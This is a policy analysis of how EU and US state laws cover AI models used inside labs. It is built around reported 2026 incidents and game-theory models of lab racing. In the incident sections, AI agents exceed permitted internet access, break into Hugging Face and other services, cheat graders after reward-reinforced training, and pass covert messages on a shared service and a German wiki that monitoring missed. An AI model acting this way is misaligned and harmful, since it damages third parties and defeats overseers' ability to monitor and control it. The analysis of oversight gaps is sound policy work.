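
The Commission has taken a firm tone but has been vague about the Act's scope. On 11 September 2026 its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control, and raised the possibility of recalls. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) also reports that the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU. The omission matters because whether the Act applies depends on that availability. A month later, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) still described it as an open question whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment.

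The Commission's actions suggest it thinks the rules cover models used only inside a lab. On 9 October it convened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel, the 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. According to the European Commission, the agenda covered loss-of-control incidents, how far people can still monitor models, and *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Self-improvement happens inside labs, so the Commission would have less reason to discuss it if it thought the rules applied only to models on the market.

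The panel then helped to write the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published after the panel met again on 23 November, the companies had to answer questions about all instances in which models had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their safety practices. By this account, the questions also covered models that were not on sale.

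In practice, the EU may get information about internal models by questioning companies that also sell models in Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic both do, so the AI Office can question them as providers, and a breach by an unreleased model is some evidence of how the same company looks after its released ones. A company can answer without conceding that the Act covers its internal models, but the AI Office has to know what to ask about.

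It knew to ask this time because the incidents had become public. Companies are supposed to report serious incidents without being asked, but that duty has gaps too. Herbosch (2026), a member of the Scientific Panel, argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

### Three gaps

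Kwon and Casper find three gaps in the rules for internal models. The first is unclear scope, which would be the easiest to close because legislators could do it with a sentence.

The second gap is that the rules are written for products that change little after release. A company selling a model has to keep it fairly stable, or its customers' software breaks. Labs face no such pressure with internal models. If a lab assesses its research agent in January, then spends February training it further every day, connecting it to new tools and copying it into five specialised versions, the assessment will no longer describe the models it is using in March.

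The Code of Practice handles this better than a fixed timetable would, because a lab must update its Model Report when it has reason to think its safety argument has been "materially undermined". But the lab decides what is material, and many small changes, each harmless alone, might never trigger an update.

Third, regulators can't see what is happening inside a lab. When a company sells a model, they can learn about it from users' complaints, researchers' tests and rivals' analysis. They have no such sources for an internal model. Kwon and Casper describe a trap in which a regulator needs facts about a model to establish that the law covers it, but can't demand those facts until it has established that. This is less of a problem in the EU than in their general account, because the AI Office already knows who the big labs are and can write to them. But it doesn't know which models they have.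 Compulsory notification at 10^25 operations should provide that information, yet a lab that never plans to sell a model in Europe can argue that it has nothing to notify.

For a model used only inside a lab, the AI Office would mainly receive the lab's safety framework, not the detailed evaluation results in a Model Report.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act explicitly mention internal use, which avoids a long argument over whether they cover it. Both require a large developer's framework to explain how it handles catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" in-house. The table draws on Kwon and Casper's comparison, which describes the laws as they stood in January 2026.

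| | EU AI Act and Code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law name internal use? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Regular reports on internal use | None specific to it | Confidential summary every quarter | Confidential summary every quarter |
| Must incident reports flag internal use? | No specific rule | Yes | Yes |
| Do developers have to register? | No, but they must notify the Commission of large models | No | Yes, every two years |
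| Whistleblower rules in the law itself? | Limited | Yes, including an anonymous channel | No |

The quarterly summary is the most useful item here, and the EU has no equivalent. It is due even if nothing has gone wrong and no model has been launched. California's whistleblower protection also matters more for internal models than for public ones, since employees may be the only people who know an internal model exists.

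Both state laws are weaker than they look in the table. Neither defines "extensively", so a lab could run a model for months and call it testing. The summaries don't have to include the underlying test results, and neither state has a way to check them. Developers still have to publish reports only when they release a model to outsiders. The EU gets far more detail than either state about the models its rules cover.

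### Home ground or later drafting?

California might have succeeded because the labs are there, or because its legislators wrote their law later. Timing explains much of the difference. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, and the EU finished it in 2024. SB 53 became law in September 2025 and the RAISE Act that December, when researchers were already writing whole reports about internal deployment. The EU's Code, finished in July 2025, did include AI research among the uses that a Model Report must describe, but a voluntary code couldn't widen the law it was based on.

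A newer bill does not necessarily cover internal models better, even in the United States. On the day California's governor signed SB 53, two US senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill defined deploying a model as releasing it outside the developer's custody. Developers would have had to hand over code and model weights on request, but the ban meant to enforce this applied only to release. As Kwon and Casper point out, a company could have run a powerful model internally for years without anyone detecting a violation.

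New York's law is the most informative comparison for Europe. It is as recent as California's and has nearly the same wording on internal use, but it covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. A model that a lab trains and uses solely in California therefore falls outside it, much as it probably falls outside the AI Act. Better drafting made New York's rule on internal use clear, but California's rule reaches more models because the models are there.

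The EU could go further by requiring any company that sells a systemic-risk model in Europe to report on its internal models too, wherever they run, as a condition of selling there. This duty would attach to the company rather than the model, so most of the clauses above would not limit it. Kwon and Casper suggest two possible triggers. One is what a model does, for instance whether the company relies on it for important work. The other is a threshold for the computing power a lab spends on running a model. The first is closer to the actual danger, but a regulator in Brussels would have to rely on the lab's own account. The second is easier to check but would cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

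The EU would get a report about a model in another country, with no inspectors there to confirm it. Californian officials are at least in the same state as the servers and the people who run them, but so far their law doesn't let them confirm a report either.

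## What the 2026 lab incidents showed

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves) got out of OpenAI's training and testing environments and used other people's computers without permission. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests. None of these incidents involved a customer, which makes them a good test of the European rules, since the main doubt about those rules is whether they apply inside a lab.

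### Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving each other messages during training on 12 May, two months before anyone outside the company noticed a problem. They did this by turning a shared internal service into a message board. By 26 May an agent had also reached the internet, which they weren't allowed to use. An OpenAI team saw both behaviours in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage the agents caused on 4 July didn't know about the message board. They had the service rebuilt, which happened to erase the board, and restarted the company's cybersecurity tests. The agents had a new board running on 8 July, the day OpenAI finished the rebuild.

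In these tests, an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. Some of the tasks may have had no known solution. Agents that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere, and between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face and took some private data and credentials. OpenAI (2026) later added that the agents had also used four accounts on other services, and that the login details for those accounts were exposed online.

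*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Most agents already had the right answer, but many kept going because they wrongly believed the grader also checked how they had found it, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had broken in, but it didn't know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI understood its own role. An alert went off at OpenAI on 19 July, and the company made the connection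 to the breach on 20 July and went public the next day.

OpenAI later found that a training run that contributed to the main model involved had reinforced this sort of cheating, which became more common during the run. The company thinks this may have made the model more likely to cheat in the tests. So training and internal deployment, two of the three risk drivers, probably both contributed to an attack by a model that OpenAI never meant to sell.

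### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents also used a dormant German-language wiki for about two months that spring, writing roughly 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. Cornelißen identifies it as the DseWiki, from Graz in Austria. Outside researchers found the posts, and public attention had been growing for about two weeks when OpenAI confirmed the story on 5 September.

The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that no monitoring caught the agents at the time. It also cites a Reuters finding that OpenAI's leadership knew about the incident weeks before saying anything. It isn't clear how they found out. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but refused to say when.

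### Anthropic's tests

Days after OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs. It found that three Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a closed simulation, but a setup error had given them a live internet connection.

Unlike the OpenAI agents, which worked their way around restrictions, the Claude models used access that Anthropic had left open by mistake. The result for the three organisations was much the same.

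| | Hugging Face | German-language wiki | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | First signs 12 May; break-in 10–13 July | About two months in spring | Summer |
| How it came to light | Hugging Face detected the break-in | Outside researchers found the posts | Anthropic reviewed old test runs |
| When the lab knew | Late May (one team, early signs); 20 July (the break-in) | Weeks before 5 September | Late July |
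| When the Commission knew | Just before 21 July | By 7 September | Just before 30 July |
| When the public knew | 16 July (the break-in); 21 July (whose agents) | Late August | 30 July |

The Commission's dates for Hugging Face and Anthropic come from an official who told reporters on 31 July that both labs had informed the Commission privately before going public. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes the official.

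### Did OpenAI have to report the break-in?

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an August analysis for the German think tank CEP, Küsters concludes that it probably did not. The main model was unreleased and the test was internal, so on this view the research exemption applied, the reporting duty on providers of marketed models did not, and OpenAI had no clear channel for a report. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch concluded in October that the incident was reportable, but that future incidents may not be.

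On 21 July, OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it had already released, as one of the models involved, but Küsters doesn't discuss it. The August report added that Sol's agents repeated part of the attack and copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

Assuming Sol was on sale in the EU, OpenAI was the provider of a marketed model that had taken part in a serious security breach, which is the situation the reporting duty was written for. The version in the tests refused fewer requests than the one customers used, but the Commission's guidelines treat versions from the same pre-training run as one model. Testing a model after its launch also doesn't count as pre-market testing.

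OpenAI would be in a much better position under the Act if Sol had not been involved, because the model that led the attack was a research prototype, and whether the Act covers such models is unsettled. OpenAI calls the prototype Internal Model 1 and describes it as comparable in scale to Sol. If the two came from the same pre-training run, the guidelines would count them as one model, and everything the prototype did would be reportable. Their similar scale doesn't prove that they did.

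The argument for a duty to report is fairly strong here, but it depends largely on chance. If all the agents had been running on the prototype, the duty would have been far more doubtful, even though the damage to Hugging Face would have been nearly the same. The next lab to have such an accident may well be testing only an unreleased model.

Another argument for coverage is that the research exemption doesn't extend to real-world testing, though MLex (2026) notes that nobody knows how this applies when a model escapes from a test and affects real systems. A lab would answer that it had planned no such test. The Act defines real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory to gather data, and an accident doesn't fit that definition. A regulator could reply that an exemption for laboratory work was never meant to cover events on somebody else's servers.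 The regulator's reading fits the exemption's purpose better, but the lab's is closer to the wording. By September, lawmakers and lawyers were discussing whether to amend the Act.

### What the EU did

When the two labs disclosed the July incidents, the Commission couldn't yet compel anyone to answer. On 31 July its officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). A day later, Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reported that the Commission was discussing cybersecurity with both labs.

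In September the Commission took a tougher tone. Its spokesman, Regnier, said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take. The recall he raised on 11 September would have done little about the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had never sold the main model and had already restricted access to it.

By 10 September, according to Cornelißen, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. This drew less notice but may have been more useful. The labs presumably agreed to it, since there is no sign that the Commission used its power to demand access.

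Both companies had also handed over documents about the incidents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Virkkunen described the Commission's questions to its scientific panel on 9 October, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

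Five days later, Virkkunen gave a speech in Dublin that didn't name the two labs. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes her as saying that the Commission was ready to "take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the rules. By late November, Uuk reports, the Commission was also asking both labs about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

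By early December, the EU had still not opened a formal investigation. If it does, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment even though they happened during internal research, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

This would be a better approach than arguing about late or missing reports. The duty to assess and mitigate risks covers the development of a model that a lab sells, and the Commission wouldn't have to prove a missed deadline. The approach would still work better for Sol than for the prototype.

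### What American authorities did

American state laws on AI helped even less with reporting. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury.

The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception has to happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face agents arguably deceived OpenAI, and the test wasn't designed to provoke that. But they injured nobody and cost relatively little money, so a higher risk of catastrophe would be hard to show. Arnold and Llerena object to this threshold because officials often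 need the report to find out whether an incident was that serious.

California officials agreed that the incident didn't meet the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The state sued OpenAI anyway on 16 November. It alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI* (2026).

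The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, is also investigating. Its inquiry covers OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies and had reportedly been under way for months, according to Telecompaper's *FTC confirms investigation into AI companies over safety concerns*. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had ordered Anthropic and OpenAI to hand over information. Later in October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios.

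The FTC didn't need an AI law for this, because it already has the power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. American authorities can also question a lab's managers under oath or ask a local court to order changes, which the EU can't easily do. But the FTC's job is to protect consumers, and an agent that attacks another company's servers isn't an obvious consumer matter.

The European and American inquiries could help each other. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators once the two sides have a confidentiality agreement. Information the Commission requests from a lab could then reach a regulator with direct power over that lab.

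### Labs can only report what they notice

A deadline that starts when a lab becomes aware of an incident is no use if the lab isn't aware of it. Küsters argues that OpenAI's agents weren't especially good at hiding. Some wrote in their reasoning that what they were doing was probably not allowed. But OpenAI's systems produce millions of these reasoning records, and a warning sign that appears throughout them can't serve as an alarm. The first usable clue came from the load on the company's computers.

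Even when somebody at a lab notices a problem, it isn't obvious when the lab as a whole becomes "aware" of it. One OpenAI team saw the message board activity in late May, but the company didn't connect its agents to Hugging Face until 20 July, about eight weeks later. If the deadline is counted from when a single employee sees something odd, labs will routinely miss it. Counting from when senior managers understand what happened would give a badly organised lab more time than a well-organised one.

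Anthropic's review found three break-ins in 141,000 runs. If each happened in a single run, a random check of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 2% chance of including any of them. The handful of random samples that the Code of Practice requires in a Model Report would almost certainly miss events this rare.

Anthropic found the break-ins because it chose to look through everything. A lab that never does this has less to report and so appears safer. Arnold and Llerena warn that voluntary disclosure has a similar problem, because a company that offers information invites more scrutiny than one that doesn't.

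### Misbehaviour that harms nobody

The wiki incident is hard to judge under the EU's rules. A regulator worried about loss of control would want to know about two months of secret communication between agents. But nobody has shown measurable harm, and The Next Web points out that the Code has no obvious deadline for reporting misbehaviour without consequences. OpenAI's report could have been on time or months late, depending on when the company found out and whether the incident counted as serious. Outsiders can't tell which, because the Commission won't disclose the filing date.

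OpenAI filed something about the wiki, but it filed no formal report on another incident, an attack by its agents in May on RubyGems, a service that distributes code to programmers. Researchers published an account of the attack on 11 September. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be before a company must report it.

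Oddly, the EU received a formal report about a disused wiki but not about an attack on software that programmers depend on. There may be a good legal explanation, but a rule that produces this result doesn't select incidents for reporting by how dangerous they are.

Küsters wants the Commission to use the Code or guidance on Article 55 to clarify how labs should report serious incidents in pre-market tests. That would help with future cases like the Hugging Face incident, but less with cases like the wiki incident unless the new rule also covered behaviour that has done no damage yet.

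### What the law compelled

Most of what anyone knows about these incidents came from the labs' own choices or from outsiders who stumbled on them.

| Information | Who received it | Did the law compel it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's private notice about Hugging Face | Commission | Disputed; probably, if Sol was on sale in the EU |
| The labs' public statements in July | Everyone | No |
| Technical report and outside investigation, August | Everyone | No |
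| OpenAI's incident report on the wiki | Commission | Unclear |
| Documents handed over before the formal requests | AI Office | No |
| Answers to the Commission's formal requests | AI Office | Yes |
| Answers to the FTC's subpoenas | FTC | Yes |

The voluntary material was by far the most informative. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts OpenAI's own report at 37 pages and the outside investigation at 91. By comparison, Arnold and Llerena say that existing incident reporting laws require little more than a date and a short summary. GovAI notes that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation after an incident.

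But a company that volunteers an investigation also sets its limits. Wijk and colleagues, two of them from the AI evaluator METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They covered events from 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the warning signs a team saw in May and the following week, when the agents attacked OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI could redact the results, but the investigators said it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from cases they flagged.

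Fischer and Presta (2026) complain in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report. That is mostly right, but the labs weren't choosing freely. Hugging Face had already gone public and called the FBI, so OpenAI would have taken a huge risk by staying silent. Both labs also informed the Commission shortly before it gained the power to fine them. Their openness in July is therefore weak evidence of what they would do about an incident that nobody else had noticed, and the RubyGems case suggests that they wouldn't always file a report.

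The formal requests are the best result of the EU's new powers so far. They covered every breach of containment, so OpenAI and Anthropic now have to search their records for incidents they may have missed. The reporting duty alone had not made them do this.

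## Whether the rules affect the race between labs

Two labs can both rush even if both want to go slowly. A lab that spends an extra month on testing bears most of the burden of the delay, in lost customers and a smaller lead, while everyone shares the benefit of a lower chance of catastrophe. The lab also has to worry that the delay will let a less careful rival take first place. To prevent this rush, a rule has to change what a lab gains by hurrying, or what its rivals gain if it doesn't.

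### A race between two labs

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster. If the winner chose 0.4, there is a 60% chance of disaster for everybody.

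A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for *enmity*. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two labs that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower reasons like this:

1. To overtake, it must make up the gap by cutting precautions, so its own safety has to be just below *s* − *d*.
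2. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *d*, since that is the chance that its AI works safely.
3. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
4. So it stays behind if *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it picks the smaller of *d*/*e* and 1. This matches the paper's result.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. If the leader chose 0.6, the follower could win with a safety of almost 0.4, which is better for the follower than the 0.3 it would get by staying behind. The leader would like to be more careful, but even with its lead it ends up with a 60% chance of disaster. Doubling the lead to 0.4 raises the leader's safety to 0.8, and with a lead of 0.5 or more it can choose total safety.

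Nobody can measure the enmity between OpenAI and Anthropic, so these percentages aren't forecasts. The model also leaves out a lot. It has one race with one winner, and it assumes that precautions always slow a lab down, though some make a product more reliable and easier to sell. In the model, a bigger lead and less enmity both make the leader safer, but it isn't obvious that a report to Brussels provides either.

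### When knowing more makes things worse

Transparency rules produce information, and Armstrong and colleagues found that information can increase the danger. The table gives the average chance of disaster under their formulas for two teams whose capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1.5.

| What each team knows | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 25% |
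| Its own capability only | 33% | 50% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 30% | 52% |

The race is safest when neither team knows how capable it or its rival is. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risks. If the teams also learn about each other, the effect depends on the gap between them. When it is wide, the follower gives up and the leader is under less pressure, but when it is narrow, both cut precautions.

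The last two rows differ by only two or three percentage points, though, while doubling the enmity adds about 20 points. When the teams know each other's capabilities, increasing their number to five also raises the risk at enmity 0.5 from 30% to 54%. So I wouldn't reject a disclosure rule on these numbers alone.

Armstrong's model assumes that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck by making the chance of winning depend on the gap between the two scores multiplied by a number *m*, called decisiveness. A team ahead by 0.1 wins about 65% of the time at *m* = 6 and about 88% of the time at *m* = 20. In the main simulation, with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above about 6, and safer when it is lower. When small leads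 don't settle the race, a team gains little by skimping on safety, and the main effect of openness is to stop weak teams from taking big risks.

The paper illustrates this with two Cold War examples. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its missiles without proving anything, and the United States, believing it was far behind, hurried to build its own. In 1961 it discovered that the Soviets had 4 missiles to its own 40. Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a close rival, but it also sped up an American programme, the one for space. Both examples fit the theory, but they don't test it, because they were chosen to illustrate it.

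It is hard to know where frontier AI falls on this scale. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology is an iteration of an existing one, which seems to describe current language models. If so, publishing labs' capabilities is risky when the labs are closely matched.

They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser's carelessness can cause one too, both sides take fewer precautions, because each gets less of the benefit of its own caution. This version seems closer to AI, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before any lab had won the race.

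*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, complicates the advice to widen the lead. In the paper's model, competitors can wait until they understand a technology better before using it. If the rivals are bitter enough, a follower that is fairly close behind may take more risks than one that has caught up, because it can only win by gambling. The paper also finds that making a technology safer can backfire, because competitors may respond by using riskier versions of it. If a regulator helps labs fix one danger, they could therefore give up some of the added safety to go faster.

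### Disclosing capability and disclosing caution

These models are mostly about revealing how capable a team is. A transparency rule could instead reveal how careful a team is, through the team's testing, monitoring and willingness to delay a launch.

Disclosing caution doesn't automatically make the race safer. In the example with a lead of 0.2, a leader that truthfully announced a safety level of 0.6 would let its rival work out exactly how to win. Disclosure helps if labs wrongly believe that their rivals are reckless, or if somebody rewards the careful ones.

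In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive describes a "Race to the Top" in which good safety practices attract recruits (Amodei, 2026). Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says that after a few such conversations those companies become much more interested in it. This is plausible, and a public disclosure rule would strengthen the effect by giving recruits something to compare. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages other labs to race as well as to adopt good safety practices.

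Separating the two kinds of information is also difficult in practice. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk, but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That worry is reasonable in a race, but the redactions leave outsiders to take the conclusions largely on trust.

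Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. The first mainly reflects capability and the second caution. The third could reflect either, depending on how much of the computing power goes to safety work.

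### A minimum for everyone

Suppose a regulator could enforce a minimum safety level of 0.5 on both labs. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider such a rule, but it is easy to add to their model. A follower with a gap of 0.2 to make up can't then overtake a leader whose safety is 0.7 or lower. The leader can therefore raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.7, well above the legal minimum, without being overtaken.

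In general, the leader picks the larger of *d*/*e* and the minimum plus *d*, capped at 1. In this example, a minimum below 0.2 would change nothing.

The result is much worse if the rule applies only to the leader. The leader must choose a safety level of at least 0.5, and the follower can then win with a level just under 0.3. Winning this way is worth more to the follower than the payoff of 0.25 it would get by staying behind, so it overtakes, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to about 70%.

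A paperwork duty has a different effect because it takes time but sets no minimum. If it lowers both labs' scores by 0.1, the gap between them stays the same, and so does the leader's safety. If it slows only the leader, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the leader's safety falls to 0.2.

| Rule (enmity 0.5, lead 0.2) | Who wins | Winner's safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 0.4 |
| Minimum of 0.5 for both labs | Leader | 0.7 |
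| Minimum of 0.5 for the leader only | Follower | Just under 0.3 |
| Paperwork that costs both labs 0.1 | Leader | 0.4 |
| Paperwork that costs only the leader 0.1 | Leader | 0.2 |

### What the European rules do to the race

The EU's rules mostly avoid revealing a lab's capabilities to its rivals, who can read little beyond the training-content summary and whatever the lab or its outside evaluators publish. This is probably fortunate, because the development plans in a Model Report would be valuable to a competitor. But the same confidentiality means that labs get little reassurance about each other's precautions.

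Holding all labs to the same duties doesn't remove the advantage of cutting corners unless those duties include a common minimum standard. The Act's duty to mitigate risks could in principle become that standard, but not while the Code's signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk. The requirement for outside testing is more uniform, but it sets only how much a lab must look for danger and doesn't limit how much danger the lab may accept.

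The burden is fairly even among the main American labs but lighter for the Chinese ones, which haven't signed the Code. A lab that stays out of Europe avoids it. If European compliance took a full month off an American lab's seven-month lead, the lab's safety in the model would fall by a seventh. The actual delay is probably shorter, because the lab can do much of the work alongside development and can launch elsewhere first.

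A delay in Europe does little to slow the race, because labs can launch elsewhere first. A lab that holds a model back from Europeans for three months can still sell it to Americans, collect data on how they use it, and use it to help develop the next model. If Europe provides a fifth of the lab's revenue, the delay costs about 5% of a year's sales, which might mean the lab buys slightly fewer chips later. In the short run, the lab could even use chips for research that would otherwise have served European customers.

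European launch dates matter much less to the race to build more capable AI than the work done inside the labs. The rules would affect the race more if labs were competing mainly for European users.

### Limits on capability

The labs have started to propose limits of their own. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 23 November that Jakub Pachocki wanted shared limits based on *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means roughly that the model's prediction of the next piece of text is as uncertain as a choice between ten equally likely options.

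A week later, OpenAI made the idea company policy in *People must remain in control of the future*, published under the names of Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI argued that cautious labs would fall behind without shared rules, and said its own September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

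This directly addresses the incentive problem, and it is much closer to the minimum in the worked example than anything in the Code. But OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that ignored it. Without a checker, each lab has to trust its rivals just when they have the most to gain from cheating.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but found three problems with using this one as a limit. The score measures only pre-training, so it misses whatever a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the figures:

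| Pair of OpenAI models | How they compare on text prediction | Anthropic's score for overall ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | GPT-4.5 is better | 137 and 149 |

A limit of this kind would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. A lab could also game the measure by changing its training so that the model scores worse but is just as capable.

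Kaplan's third objection is the most serious for catastrophic risk. If labs can't improve their models through pre-training, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase high scores. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some of the recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures would be better but harder to agree on, since each lab would have to accept the others' tests.

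A capability limit could also let rivals catch up while the leading lab waits at the limit. The labs would then be almost level when the limit loosened, which is the most dangerous position in Armstrong's model. The safeguards required for passing the limit would have to be strict enough to offset that danger.

### Washington's part

Any binding version of these proposals would need the American government. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

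The Accord includes Meta, which refused to sign the European Code, and common standards for internal controls could become a modest minimum. But having a safety team and an auditor doesn't limit how fast a company develops AI, and a company that broke its promise would mainly risk embarrassment and anger from the White House.

Congress is considering stronger measures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three main proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

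| Proposal | What distinguishes it | Effect on the race if passed |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Could stop a dangerous model, but sets no common minimum in advance |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Weakens the incentive to rush a launch |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside labs; power to limit how fast capabilities grow | Could slow development itself |

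Only the SAFE AI Act directly addresses the pace of development, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time at the current rate of progress.

Amodei wants legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the labs, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a way to pace frontier AI development. The first two look a lot like European law, but the last two go well beyond it.

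### Seeds or substitutes?

European rules could affect the race indirectly, by making an international agreement to slow down easier to reach. Any such agreement needs common measurements, a way to report incidents, and people who know how to check a lab's claims. The EU is already developing all three. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, called for common measurements, incident reporting protocols, and compatible national and international standards. Negotiators could borrow from the Code's reports and deadlines.

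The EU is also pushing for an agreement. It backs Finland and Norway's initiative for an international monitoring body. Uuk notes that the recent open letter asked EU leaders to support Canada's proposal for a Technology Stability Board for AI. Virkkunen cites the Hugging Face attack to argue that such incidents often cross borders and are likely to recur.

The rules could instead take the place of an agreement. A government with an AI law can tell voters that it has dealt with the problem, and a lab can point to its European paperwork when asked to slow down. Reading Model Reports also takes time that the AI Office's few dozen safety specialists could spend designing a treaty. An American administration that already resents European tech rules might also reject a global standard because it looks European.

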